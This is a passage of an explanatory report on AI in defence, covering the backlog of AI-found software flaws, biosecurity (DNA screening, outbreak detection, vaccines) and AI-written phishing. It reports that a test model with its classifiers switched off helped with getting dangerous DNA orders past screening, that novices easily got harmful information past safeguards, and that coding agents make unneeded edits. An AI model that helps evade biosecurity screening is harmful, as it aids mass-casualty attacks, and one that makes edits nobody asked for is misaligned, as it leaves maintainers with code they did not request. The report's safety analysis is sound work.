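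The missing permission check in the same program is among the hardest flaws to confirm. When a stranger requests a patient's record and gets it, the program doesn't crash. It runs as written, and the same response would be correct if the patient's doctor had made the request. To recognise the flaw, a model needs information about who is allowed to see which records, such as whether a nurse can open those of patients on another ward. That information may be in the hospital's policy, or it may be known only to the staff.

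Once someone has written down a rule that a program should follow, a model can test the program against it thousands of times. Sometimes the rule is already public, as with a technical standard. Trail of Bits had models compare programs that implement the same standard, since a difference in behaviour suggests that at least one of them is wrong. People with security training also still find permission flaws with the models' help. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes reports that closed a gap in the permission checks at python.org, the website of the Python programming language.

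Anthropic's public list follows the same pattern. By November it had published 95 entries from the standard catalogue of vulnerabilities, of which 65 are memory errors of the two kinds described above and five are failures to check someone's identity or permissions. The list isn't a fair sample of all software, however, because many of its projects are written in C, a language in which memory errors are common, and a search that relies on crashes will mostly find flaws that cause crashes. A company that runs such a search and fixes everything it finds may still have a program that gives records to people who aren't authorised to see them.

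### Reporting, patching and installing

A software maker that finds a flaw itself can start on a patch immediately, but an outsider has to report the flaw first, normally in private. By convention, the finder keeps the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out if that happens sooner, to give users time to update.

Models can write the patch too, and it is easy to check that the reproducer no longer works. Checking that the patch breaks nothing else is harder, because a project's tests cover only what someone thought to test. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 7,660 successful repairs and other changes by 18 frontier models. On one widely used set of tasks, 11% of the pieces of code in an average AI-written patch were unnecessary, and 89% of those pieces changed what the program did. Human developers' patches for the same tasks were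 slightly worse, with about 14% unnecessary, so this is more a reason to review patches carefully than to reject AI-written ones.

The effects of successive patches are more worrying. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, gave agents sequences of three maintenance tasks in real Python projects. On the later tasks, agents succeeded 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own earlier changes than on the developers' versions. The gap was 14 points when success also required the program to keep passing its earlier tests. Code may therefore become harder to fix if a project lets agents patch hundreds of flaws without close review.

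For these reasons, people still decide whether a patch goes in, and users then have to install it.

### The Glasswing funnel

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using Mythos Preview to secure important software, shows where flaws get stuck. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, the company gave these figures for its own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects:

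| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| High or critical, reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The model was usually right that a flaw existed but overrated its severity in more than a third of the cases that people checked. Even so, if the unchecked flaws resemble the checked ones, the 6,202 include nearly 3,900 that are truly high or critical. The big losses come afterwards. People had checked only 28% of the serious candidates, and maintainers had patched 14% of those that Anthropic reported. (The 530 aren't all drawn from the 1,094. Some maintainers asked for unchecked reports, and Anthropic counted 175 of those as serious on the model's word.)

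Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were still well within the 90 days, some maintainers had fixed flaws without announcing it, and the people doing the fixing were overloaded. On average, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch.

Later figures can be used to test the first of these reasons. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the May totals for all severities, and the dashboard itself gives the November totals.

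| All severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the backlog of unpatched flaws tripled. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by May, more than 900 of those early reports would still have had no known patch after five months. Some were probably duplicates that Anthropic has since stopped counting, but the 90-day window still explains much less of the backlog in November than it did in May.

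Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived. The backlog may be somewhat smaller than it appears, because Anthropic still can't see every unannounced fix, and some of the 3,225 reports it sent directly to maintainers may be wrong. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports, so more than a quarter had received no reply.

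Confirming flaws has also become a bottleneck. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates and judged 94.2% of those reviewed to be real. With so few false alarms, it may make sense to spend less time checking whether each flaw exists and more time on its severity and patch.

### Where repairs keep up

Companies that own their code and employ people to fix it have done much better. Mozilla used a single release of Firefox to fix the 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had helped it find. Anthropic reported that businesses using its Claude Security tool, which ran on a weaker model, had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It said they were this fast largely because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to go through volunteers.

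GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 more flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity, and Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after it received the reports. Some of the 81 may have been in new code. A company can keep such flaws from accumulating by checking each change as programmers make it. OpenAI's researchers found five exploitable flaws in Chrome's V8 component, and Google fixed three of them within days of their appearing in the code.

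Google has tried to automate both finding and repairing flaws. In 2025 its analysts saw signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw in the SQLite database program, and Big Sleep, Google's agent for finding flaws, located it in time for a fix. A second agent, CodeMender, writes patches and has other models check that the patches don't change anything else. Google announced in October 2025 that CodeMender had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that its researchers had reviewed each one before sending it. These were finished repairs, though few compared with the thousands of flaws that models now find.

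DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge required AI systems to patch software flaws as well as find them. In the 2025 final, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They fixed nearly as many flaws as they found, at least where an automatic test could decide whether a patch worked and no maintainer had to approve it.

The largest run so far has been on the Linux kernel. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a fully automatic process that searches for flaws, confirms them, tries to exploit them and writes patches. In one run it produced patches for 948 flaws that would let someone with an ordinary account on a computer take complete control of it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw, which is cheap considering how many machines run Linux.

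Human maintainers have to accept a patch before it enters the Linux kernel, although OpenAI says they are moving quickly. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, adds that people were already discussing a third of the flaws in public, so a defender who waited to fix those would have been relying on attackers not to read the discussion.

### Volunteers with too many reports

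Many widely used programs depend on a few people. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94% of the popular open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year. Many maintainers are volunteers, and one of them may need an evening to read a report, reproduce the flaw and reply, even if a model produced the report for a few dollars. Maintainers were already receiving a large number of bad AI-generated reports before the good ones arrived, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

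Even the Linux kernel, which has far more developers than most projects, has struggled. In July 2026 its security team published 432 vulnerabilities in two days, according to SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes maintainers who describe themselves as "completely overwhelmed". These counts overstate the danger, because the kernel team may list any bug fix with some bearing on security, but somebody still has to deal with each one.

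Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, thought in November that the worst of the flood might be over. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that one part of the kernel received more AI-written fixes than bug reports that month.

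### Patches, money and updates

Sending the maintainer a patch along with the report helps only if the patch is good. A bad patch can be worse than none, since the maintainer has to understand both the flaw and the mistake in the proposed repair. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that in November 2026 a reviewer gave up work on the Linux kernel's memory management because of the time wasted on poor AI-written patches.

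OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme therefore pays security engineers to do the checking. They reproduce each flaw, remove duplicates, correct the severity and prepare a patch in the form that the project prefers, and the maintainers decide what to accept. The maintainers of aiohttp, a networking library, almost immediately fixed the flaws that Trail of Bits reported. By August 2026 the programme covered 41 projects, and OpenAI counted 858 findings, 263 patches and 143 accepted patches, or about one accepted patch for every six findings. That share was probably higher than Anthropic's at the time, but the two companies count findings differently, and their efforts differ more in scale. Skilled engineers are scarce, and 41 projects are a small part of the open-source software that companies rely on.

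More money would help defenders repair flaws. OpenAI has committed $17 million in credits and direct support to open-source security, and Anthropic is working with Alpha-Omega, a project that helps maintainers sort through reports of flaws. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, recommends that Congress pay for repairs at open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities. It also cautions that the best results from AI repair still come from pilots and controlled settings. Model credits are the easiest support for an AI company to give, but a maintainer who already has more findings than time to address them may need a salary more.

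The Linux kernel's developers have changed their rules for reporting flaws. Rudra (2026) explains in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that first-time reporters must now send one report and wait until a maintainer confirms that it is in good shape before sending more. Maintainers will probably drop a report if its sender doesn't answer their questions within seven days. Reporters must also treat any flaw they found with AI as public from the start. They post the fix openly so that others can test it, but send the reproducer, which triggers the flaw, to the maintainers privately.

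This rule exists because two parties can find the same flaw independently, which is called rediscovery. The kernel's developers have noticed that several researchers often report the same AI-found flaw within a day. Attackers with similar tools have probably found it too, so 90 days of secrecy would mostly delay the repair. But attackers can also study the fix before most users have it, so the rule is good where updates arrive within days but risky for a hospital that takes months to install them.

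As flaws are repaired faster, the patches therefore have to be installed faster too. After the 432 vulnerabilities in July, Jan Schaumann, a security architect at the internet company Akamai, suggested that organisations might stop judging each patch separately and update all their machines every week. Schaumann acknowledged that this would be hard for large organisations with long testing procedures and contracts to honour. Small organisations can often let their software update itself, so they don't need to understand the flaws either.

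### Removing whole classes of flaws

Writing software in a way that makes certain flaws impossible is a more lasting defence than repairing flaws one at a time, which never ends if programmers keep adding new ones. C and C++ rely on the programmer to keep track of memory, while memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java do it automatically. In these languages, a name too long for the space set aside for it causes an error message or a crash instead of overwriting other data.

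Reducing memory errors could prevent a lot of harm. Google and Microsoft have each found that these errors made up about 70% of the serious flaws in some of their main products. In Google's Android system, they fell from 76% of vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Google achieved this mostly by writing new code in memory-safe languages and leaving the old code alone. It reasoned that flaws are concentrated in recent code because people gradually find the ones in old code.

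AI weakens that argument for leaving old code alone. OpenAI's models found a 23-year-old memory error in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. If models can find such flaws cheaply, old code is less safe than its long record suggests, and there is more reason to rewrite it. Models also make the rewriting cheaper. DARPA is funding research on translating C into Rust automatically.

A rewrite has its own risks. Other programs may depend on undocumented quirks of the old version, and the new version can introduce logic errors. Rust also lets programmers switch off some of its protections in marked sections, and automatic translation tends to produce many of these. A crash is better than a break-in, but it is still serious in a life-support machine. Rust also wouldn't stop a records program from giving a record to a stranger if the programmers had left out the permission check.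 On Anthropic's list, 30 of the 95 entries aren't classed as memory errors, and memory-safe languages would have done little about most of those.

Developers can also keep the old programming language and add automatic checks, which takes less work than rewriting the code in a new one. Google used CodeMender to add such checks to part of libwebp, an image display library with a flaw that attackers used in 2023 to break into iPhones. Google says the checks would have prevented attackers from exploiting that flaw. The checks slow the program slightly, but maintainers can keep working with code they know.

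Formal verification goes further by using mathematical proof. Engineers write a specification, which states precisely what the program must do, and then prove that the code meets it for every possible input. A small, simple program checks each step of the proof. A correct proof rules out even a flaw that appears for only one input in a trillion, which millions of tests would probably miss.

The best-known example of formal verification is seL4, an operating system kernel whose developers completed the main proof in 2009. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. At that rate, the more than 30 million lines of the Linux kernel would take about 69,000 person-years, and proofs usually get harder as programs grow. Formal verification has therefore made most sense for small, critical components, such as the code that encrypts messages or keeps one program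 from reading another's memory.

AI models could change formal verification more than almost any other part of defence. Proving that a program is secure is slow, skilled work that models could take on. The proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. Attackers get little from the same ability, since a proof that a program is secure doesn't help anyone break into it.

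People would still have to get the specification right. Suppose it says that only a patient's own doctor may open a record. The program could meet that specification and still lock out the emergency department, or leave an unprotected copy in a nightly backup that the specification never mentions. A model can suggest cases people have forgotten, but the hospital has to decide what the rule should be.

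A proof also depends on assumptions about the world outside the program. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in the design of common processors that could leak private data even from error-free programs. Even a good proof won't keep the records safe if a clerk reads out a password to a caller claiming to be from the IT department.

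## Biology: why attackers lead and what models can do for defence

Stopping a new disease usually takes much longer than patching a program. Defenders have to design a vaccine, test it on volunteers, make hundreds of millions of doses and persuade people to take them, all while the disease spreads. This is a large part of why many specialists think biology favours attackers. AI models can speed up much of the scientific work, but the slowest steps happen in clinics and factories.

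### Five differences between attack and defence

Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND published *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* in August 2025. According to *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), a summary of the report, attackers have the advantage in speed, cost, the number of possible threats and tolerance of failure. Defenders have the advantage only in access to tools and knowledge.

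Speed matters because a contagious disease spreads by itself, while someone has to make and deliver every dose of vaccine. An outbreak that starts with ten people and doubles every week reaches about 160,000 people after 14 weeks and more than 10 million after 20. Only diseases that pass from person to person can spread this way. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, points out that almost all modern bioterrorist attacks used substances that don't spread between people, and that they harmed dozens of people at a time. The attacker's lead is therefore largest for attacks with contagious diseases, which terrorists have hardly tried.

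*Asymmetries in Biosecurity* suggests that making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, put it below $100,000, while vaccines and stockpiles for a whole population cost billions. These figures leave out the cost of an attacker's failed attempts. They also count hospitals and vaccine factories as defence costs, though people need them anyway because of natural disease.

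A rough calculation can allow for both. Suppose an attempt costs $200,000 and the defences cost $5 billion, which makes the balance 1:25,000. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, each success costs the attacker $20 million on average. If natural disease would justify nine-tenths of the defence spending, attackers account for only $500 million. The balance is then 1:25. These numbers are invented, but they show that attackers can keep a clear lead even after a thousandfold correction.

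Attackers can also choose among more than 1,500 known human pathogens, while defenders have to prepare for all of them and for engineered ones too. In *The Defender's Advantage*, aghuff replies that defenders can build general platforms, such as a sequencing network that spots whatever is spreading, and reuse them against every later threat, while attackers have to start each plot from the beginning. This argument works well for sequencing and clean air, which don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance. It is weaker for vaccines, because each disease needs a new vaccine design and new trials, even if the factory is very flexible.

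An attacker whose experiment fails can try again, but each attempt takes time and supplies, and gives a supplier, a neighbour or the police another chance to notice. A defender who misses even one release of a contagious pathogen may face a pandemic, though health workers can still contain the outbreak if they find it early.

### Working in secret

The defenders' one advantage is substantial. Governments and drug companies have money, good laboratories and colleagues they can consult. An attacker who isn't backed by a state can't hire an experienced technician without explaining the project, or ask a supplier why an experiment keeps failing.

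In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026), who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, argues against the gloomiest forecasts. Kaelber thinks AI already beats experts at certain design tasks but can't give anyone the physical supplies needed to make a virus. On this view, the danger from AI resembles the danger from natural pandemics and older weapons programmes, and the best protection is to get better at stopping the viruses we already know.

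A lack of motive also protects people. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 new PhDs in biology and medicine every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. The deadliest in modern American history, a series of contaminated letters in 2001, killed five people.

That is reassuring about biologists, but less so about a world in which many more people have their abilities. Suppose one person in ten million would attempt an attack if they could. Among a million trained people, the expected number of attackers is 0.1. If AI gave the same abilities to 100 million people, the expected number would be ten, even though the share of people willing to attack had not changed. A model can also privately answer questions that an attacker would be afraid to ask a colleague.

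For this reason, a tool that helps both sides equally may still make things worse. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange gives the example of protein design, which can improve both vaccines and pathogens but leaves the attacker's other advantages in place. Halving both sides' costs keeps the ratio at 1:25 but makes an attack affordable to more people.

### What models add for attackers

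AI has so far helped beginners much more with answering biology questions on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The comparison with experts somewhat favours the novices, because they had ample time, while the experts had at most half an hour for each question and no AI. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so people with more practice using the models would probably have gained more.

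Safeguards did little to slow them down. About 90% of the participants reported little difficulty in getting information that could be useful for harm.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues used models of the same generation. Hardly anyone completed the core tasks, with or without AI, although specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to do so. AI seems to have helped most with keeping cells alive. The AI group succeeded at this more often (69%, compared with 55% of the internet group) and about six days sooner. AI helped least where participants needed exact DNA sequences, because the models often got these wrong.

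The organisers also provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials. A real attacker would have to obtain both without attracting attention and join up steps that the trial kept separate. But newer models are less likely to make mistakes such as wrong sequences. The trial is better evidence that manual skill is a barrier than that AI can't help people overcome it. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) likewise describes the large amount of manual laboratory work as an obstacle to making weapons.

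More recently, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, found that GPT-6.2 Astra answered about 61% of questions correctly on a test of practical virology, compared with about 22% for experts (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). This was only three percentage points better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two other tests. SecureBio concluded that the model was not a distinct step up in biological ability. The scores exclude questions the model refused, so they measure the model's knowledge rather than how much of it the public can get.

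SecureBio's most useful finding came from testing an early version of the model after OpenAI had switched off its classifiers (separate filters), leaving only the model's training to stop misuse. That version refused only 2.1% of requests for help in getting dangerous DNA orders past manufacturers' checks, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported the problem, and before releasing the model on 17 November, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request.

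Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users probably would not have noticed the weakness. The weakness still mattered because a determined user may trick the classifiers, and a developer may switch them off for trusted customers. The repair took days, which is unusually fast for a defence in this field.

AI tools that design proteins and viruses add to the risk from chatbots. Kaelber reports that about one in a thousand computer-designed proteins attached to its target as intended in 2022, and about half did by 2025. As a result, a small team can now attempt work that used to need a large one. In August 2026, scientists reported in *Science* that they had made viruses designed by AI. These viruses infect only bacteria, according to Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses*. Guerra adds that the work took elite scientists, excellent equipment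 and hundreds of trial designs, and that AI can't yet design viruses that infect people.

Specialised tools like these are often free to download, so the safeguards a developer puts on its own chatbot don't affect them. Kaelber therefore expects safeguards on frontier models to achieve less in biology than in computer security.

### Checking DNA orders

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from manufacturers. In synthesis screening, the manufacturer checks that the customer is a legitimate researcher and compares the order with a list of dangerous sequences. If there is a match, an expert reviews the order before the manufacturer makes the DNA. The manufacturer also keeps a record so that investigators can trace the order later.

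Comparing sequences against a list works badly when a sequence does the same thing as a listed one but looks different. Nabi's *Biodefense blind spot* describes how a team led by Microsoft researchers demonstrated this weakness in October 2025. Working only on computers, they used protein-design tools to produce altered versions of dangerous proteins and found that manufacturers' screening software missed many of them. Moulange told 80,000 Hours that the tools were ordinary open-weight ones, so others could have done the same.

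Before publishing, the team worked with the makers of the screening software to repair it. According to EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, the repaired software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

How much the 3% matters depends on what manufacturers do about the 97% of designs that the software flags. Suppose an attacker orders ten such designs, and the software has a 3% chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one gets through is about 26%, but the software will almost certainly flag some of the others. If the manufacturer only declines those orders, the attacker can keep trying, whereas reporting them would probably expose the plot. Reporting suspicious orders may therefore be worth more than raising the detection rate from 97% to 98%.

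AI models can improve screening by predicting what a sequence would do, even if it doesn't resemble anything on a list. But they can also raise false alarms. If the software wrongly flags 1% of a manufacturer's 100,000 legitimate orders, experts have to review 1,000 orders while researchers wait for their DNA. A model could do the first review too, though a person would still have to decide the hard cases.

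The law leaves a bigger gap than the software does. Harvard's Belfer Center says American rules have improved screening for federally funded research but don't bind every private DNA manufacturer, so an attacker can look for one that doesn't screen orders. Guerra reports that the heads of all the leading AI companies endorsed an approach to screening in June 2026, and that Congress has a bill to consider. Guerra would also apply the checks to sales of machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA.

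Even universal screening would not stop some attackers, because people with enough skill can grow biological material without ordering DNA. Screening also has to keep improving. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored about 70% on SecureBio's test of evading commercial screening software, so screening partly depends on AI companies keeping that ability from the public.

### Noticing an outbreak early

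A laboratory can sample a city's sewage every week and read the millions of fragments of genetic material in it. Most come from harmless microbes. A program compares each sample with earlier ones and looks for fragments that keep becoming more common, as those from a spreading pathogen would. Because the program looks for growth rather than a particular germ, it could detect an engineered pathogen that nobody has seen before. EA Crux Project credits the Nucleic Acid Observatory with pioneering this approach.

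Models can help sort the genetic fragments sequenced from sewage and work out what an unfamiliar one might be. They can also search clinic records and local news for clusters of unusual illness, which may be quicker where nobody is sequencing sewage.

Detecting an outbreak a few weeks earlier can greatly reduce the number of people infected before a vaccine is ready. In the outbreak that starts with ten people and doubles every week, suppose a vaccine is ready 14 weeks after somebody notices the disease. If somebody notices it in week 10, about 168 million people will have caught it by the time the vaccine is ready, compared with about 10 million if somebody notices it in week 6. A real outbreak would slow down as people stayed at home, but four weeks' extra warning would still help a great deal.

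Detecting an outbreak early is valuable because few people are ill yet, but that also makes it hard. Their germs make up a tiny part of a city's sewage, and a system sensitive enough to find them will also raise false alarms. Officials then have to act on uncertain evidence. According to the Belfer Center, public health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread.

Detection may also prevent attacks if investigators can show where a pathogen came from. A government that expects others to trace an attack back to it has a strong reason not to launch one. Moulange considers tracing one of the few abilities in biology that clearly favour defenders, because tools that link an engineered sequence to a region or laboratory don't help anyone make one. CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, treats detection and attribution as central because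 states would probably use biological weapons covertly.

The threat of exposure does little to deter someone who wants the credit or expects to die. Wrongly blaming a state could also be dangerous, so attribution needs more than a model's guess about where a sequence came from. CGSR thinks that the technology for a strong defence largely exists but that nobody has yet combined it into a working system.

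### Designing vaccines and treatments

A vaccine shows the immune system a harmless version or piece of a pathogen so the body can recognise the real pathogen later. Once scientists know a pathogen's genetic sequence, models can predict the shapes of its proteins and suggest which piece to use. Models can also design treatments, such as proteins that attach to a virus and block it. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Claude designed proteins that attached to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. Anthropic doesn't make protein design generally available in its most capable model, because the same skill could help an attacker.

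But vaccine design was already quick. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists designed vaccines within days of learning the virus's sequence, and regulators authorised the first about 11 months later. If developing a vaccine takes 300 days, including ten for design, a model that does the design in one day shortens the process by 3%.

Most of the rest is testing, which has to be large enough to detect rare harms. If a vaccine seriously harms one person in 10,000, giving it to 100 million people harms 10,000 of them. A trial needs about 30,000 volunteers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case. Models can help choose better candidates, find volunteers and prepare documents for regulators, but they can't make a volunteer's immune system respond faster. After testing, factories still have to make the doses.

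Money can be a bigger obstacle than science. Moulange recalls that the drug company GlaxoSmithKline spent 24 years developing a tuberculosis vaccine, then largely set it aside in favour of a shingles vaccine based on the same technology. A model that produced another ten promising tuberculosis vaccines wouldn't have changed that decision.

Models may therefore help most before an outbreak, when scientists could use them to design vaccines for whole families of viruses and take those vaccines through early trials. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines, wants to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of a new threat. Guerra argues that fast responses to natural outbreaks also deter attackers, who have less to gain if they expect the world to contain the disease. CEPI had a chance to demonstrate such a response in 2026, when it funded a fast-track vaccine for an Ebola outbreak in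 central Africa.

### Masks and clean air

Physical protection works even when the pathogen is unknown. A good mask or air filter stops particles carrying a new virus just as well as those carrying an old one, so an attacker gains nothing against these defences by choosing something unfamiliar. Ultraviolet light of a suitable wavelength can also kill germs in the air. EA Crux Project says it can inactivate more than 95% of airborne pathogens in occupied rooms without harming people, though the effect in a real room depends on where the lamps are and how the air moves.

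Several imperfect measures can together stop a disease that is already spreading, as long as people use them. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If cleaner air halves that number and masks cut the remainder by 40%, each infects 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak shrinks. This is the best answer to the claim that defenders must stop every attack.

This is also where AI helps least. A model could simulate how air moves through a school or search for cheaper filter materials, but people still have to buy the filters and fit them. Scharfman and Strahle warn that physical defences won't improve at the pace of computing, while AI help for attackers might. Masks and filters also can't stop a disease that spreads through food or water. But they do reduce ordinary flu and colds, so the money spent on them isn't wasted if no attack comes.

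### Rosalind Biodefense

OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes Rosalind Biodefense, an early-access programme for these defences that the company announced in May 2026. The programme gives selected developers free use of GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research introduced that April, to build tools against natural or deliberate outbreaks. Universities, nonprofits and companies anywhere in the world can apply if their work has a clear public benefit. OpenAI also opened the model to selected agencies of the United States and its allies that work on public health and biological defence.

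The first partners, which OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists, cover several of the defences above:

- Fourth Eon Biosecurity is developing screening that looks at what an ordered sequence would do.
- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wants to identify better candidates for vaccines and treatments by combining AI with simulation and laboratory tests.
- The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model to sort through altered enzymes, partly for treatments and partly to understand new threats.
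- CEPI has access for its work on the 100-day goal.

This partly answers Moulange's complaint, made before the programme existed, that colleagues working on pandemic preparedness had received no special access from any major AI company. But Moulange also warned that a tool becomes a defence only when somebody uses it to do something better than before, and OpenAI's announcement describes only what the partners intend to do. Moulange suggests measuring whether tools improve defensive work through randomised trials of experts in defence, like those researchers already run on novices. Such trials would be much more informative than a list of partners.

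The value of a head start depends on the defence. Suppose defenders get a model three months before attackers have anything comparable. A screening company could use the time to test its software against new designs and send the improved version to manufacturers, and a sewage laboratory could improve its analysis. But three months isn't enough to take a vaccine through trials, build a factory or put new ventilation in a country's hospitals. Screening and parts of detection are the only biological defences that can be improved just by changing software, as cyber defences can. The others need a head start of years, or a decision to start building before anyone knows what the threat will be.

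### Restricting access as well

Because defences take so long to build, many biosecurity specialists also want to make attacks harder. RAND's August 2026 strategy (Guerra et al.) recommends nine measures in four groups, which Axios describes as managing access to dangerous information, disrupting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse and deterring attackers. The strategy includes public health preparedness mainly as a way to discourage attacks. RAND's *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development*, an earlier list of seven priorities, also favoured making attacks harder. It included removing dangerous knowledge from models and filtering requests to biological design tools, alongside better detection and tracing of outbreaks.

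The emphasis makes sense for the events RAND had in mind. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) explains that the strategy covers only disasters about ten times the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and concentrates on preventing a release. Restrictions can also shift the balance without any new vaccine. In the earlier example, a successful attack cost $20 million and the defences against it cost $500 million. If restrictions meant that attackers needed five times as many attempts for each success, a success would cost $100 million, and the balance would improve from 1:25 to 1:5.

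Different measures work against different attackers. RAND describes six types, from a person or small group with few resources to a state whose science is close to America's. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker with little training. It won't stop a state, but a state has more to lose from retaliation. Ideologically driven groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter. Screening alone or the threat of retaliation alone would therefore leave some attackers unchecked.

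RAND also recommends that AI companies, DNA manufacturers and government agencies share warning signs. An AI company may see a few odd questions from someone who also places an odd order with a DNA manufacturer. Each has an innocent explanation, but together they might justify a visit from the police. Sharing these signs would require privacy rules, since nearly all the odd questions will come from students and researchers.

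The most contested proposal is to restrict access to the data that biological design tools learn from. These collections link the genetic sequences of viruses to properties such as how easily they spread. Drug companies mostly keep their data to themselves, but much of what universities collect is free to download. Guerra would give legitimate scientists tiered access, with the strictest checks for the data most useful for causing harm, but concedes that restrictions could slow life-saving research.

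Several of RAND's measures would be much less effective if the United States adopted them alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build. Guerra told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology, but the design tools have improved so fast that measures four years away may come too late. Restrictions on data also have to give legitimate researchers access quickly, because a team designing a vaccine in the first week of an outbreak needs some of the same data that RAND wants to keep from attackers.

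## Fraud, impersonation and influence campaigns

Fraud exploits people's judgement, which can't be fixed with a software patch. Each hospital has to train its own payment clerks not to trust a voice just because it sounds like the finance director's, and then train their replacements. AI has made it much cheaper to fake that voice, or an email or video to go with it. But a fraudster also needs the clerk to send money, so hospitals and banks can defend against fraud by changing how payments work.

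### The price of a personal message

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. They work better when written for one particular person, but writing them that way used to take a lot of time. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with about 7,700 people at a university, in which AI wrote personalised emails. Of those who received one, 10.0% clicked the link, compared with about 4% for generic emails. Emails that the researchers personalised by hand had the highest click rate, 24.2%, but they sent only 100, which took nearly 12 hours to write. The AI emails each took about 45 seconds to write and cost about three cents.

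Suppose a gang has 10,000 addresses, pays its writers $20 an hour, and receives $2,000 from one in every 500 people who click.

| | Generic | Personalised by AI | Personalised by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing 10,000 emails | Almost nothing | $300 | $24,000 |
| People who click | 400 | 1,000 | 2,400 |
| People who pay | 0.8 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Takings | $1,600 | $4,000 | $9,600 |
| Profit or loss | $1,600 | $3,700 | −$14,400 |

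The AI emails fail 99.98% of the time and still bring in about 13 times what they cost. The handwritten ones fool more people but lose money, so without AI the gang would save them for rich targets. The payment figures are invented, because Czybik and colleagues measured clicks rather than losses. The figures also leave out the gang's other costs.

Better models may close the gap with human writers. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found that 54% of recipients clicked on fully automated emails, the same share as for emails by human experts. The study had only 101 participants, though, whereas Czybik and colleagues tested thousands of people who had just received a reminder about phishing. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation makes large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable.

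Fake video is cheap too. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used three free video models to make five-second clips of people speaking in public. Each clip took 3 to 33 minutes on one high-end chip. If the chip rents for $4 an hour, a clip costs 20 cents to $2.20. The rewards can be far larger. In one well-known case, a finance worker paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer.

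### Losses and complaints

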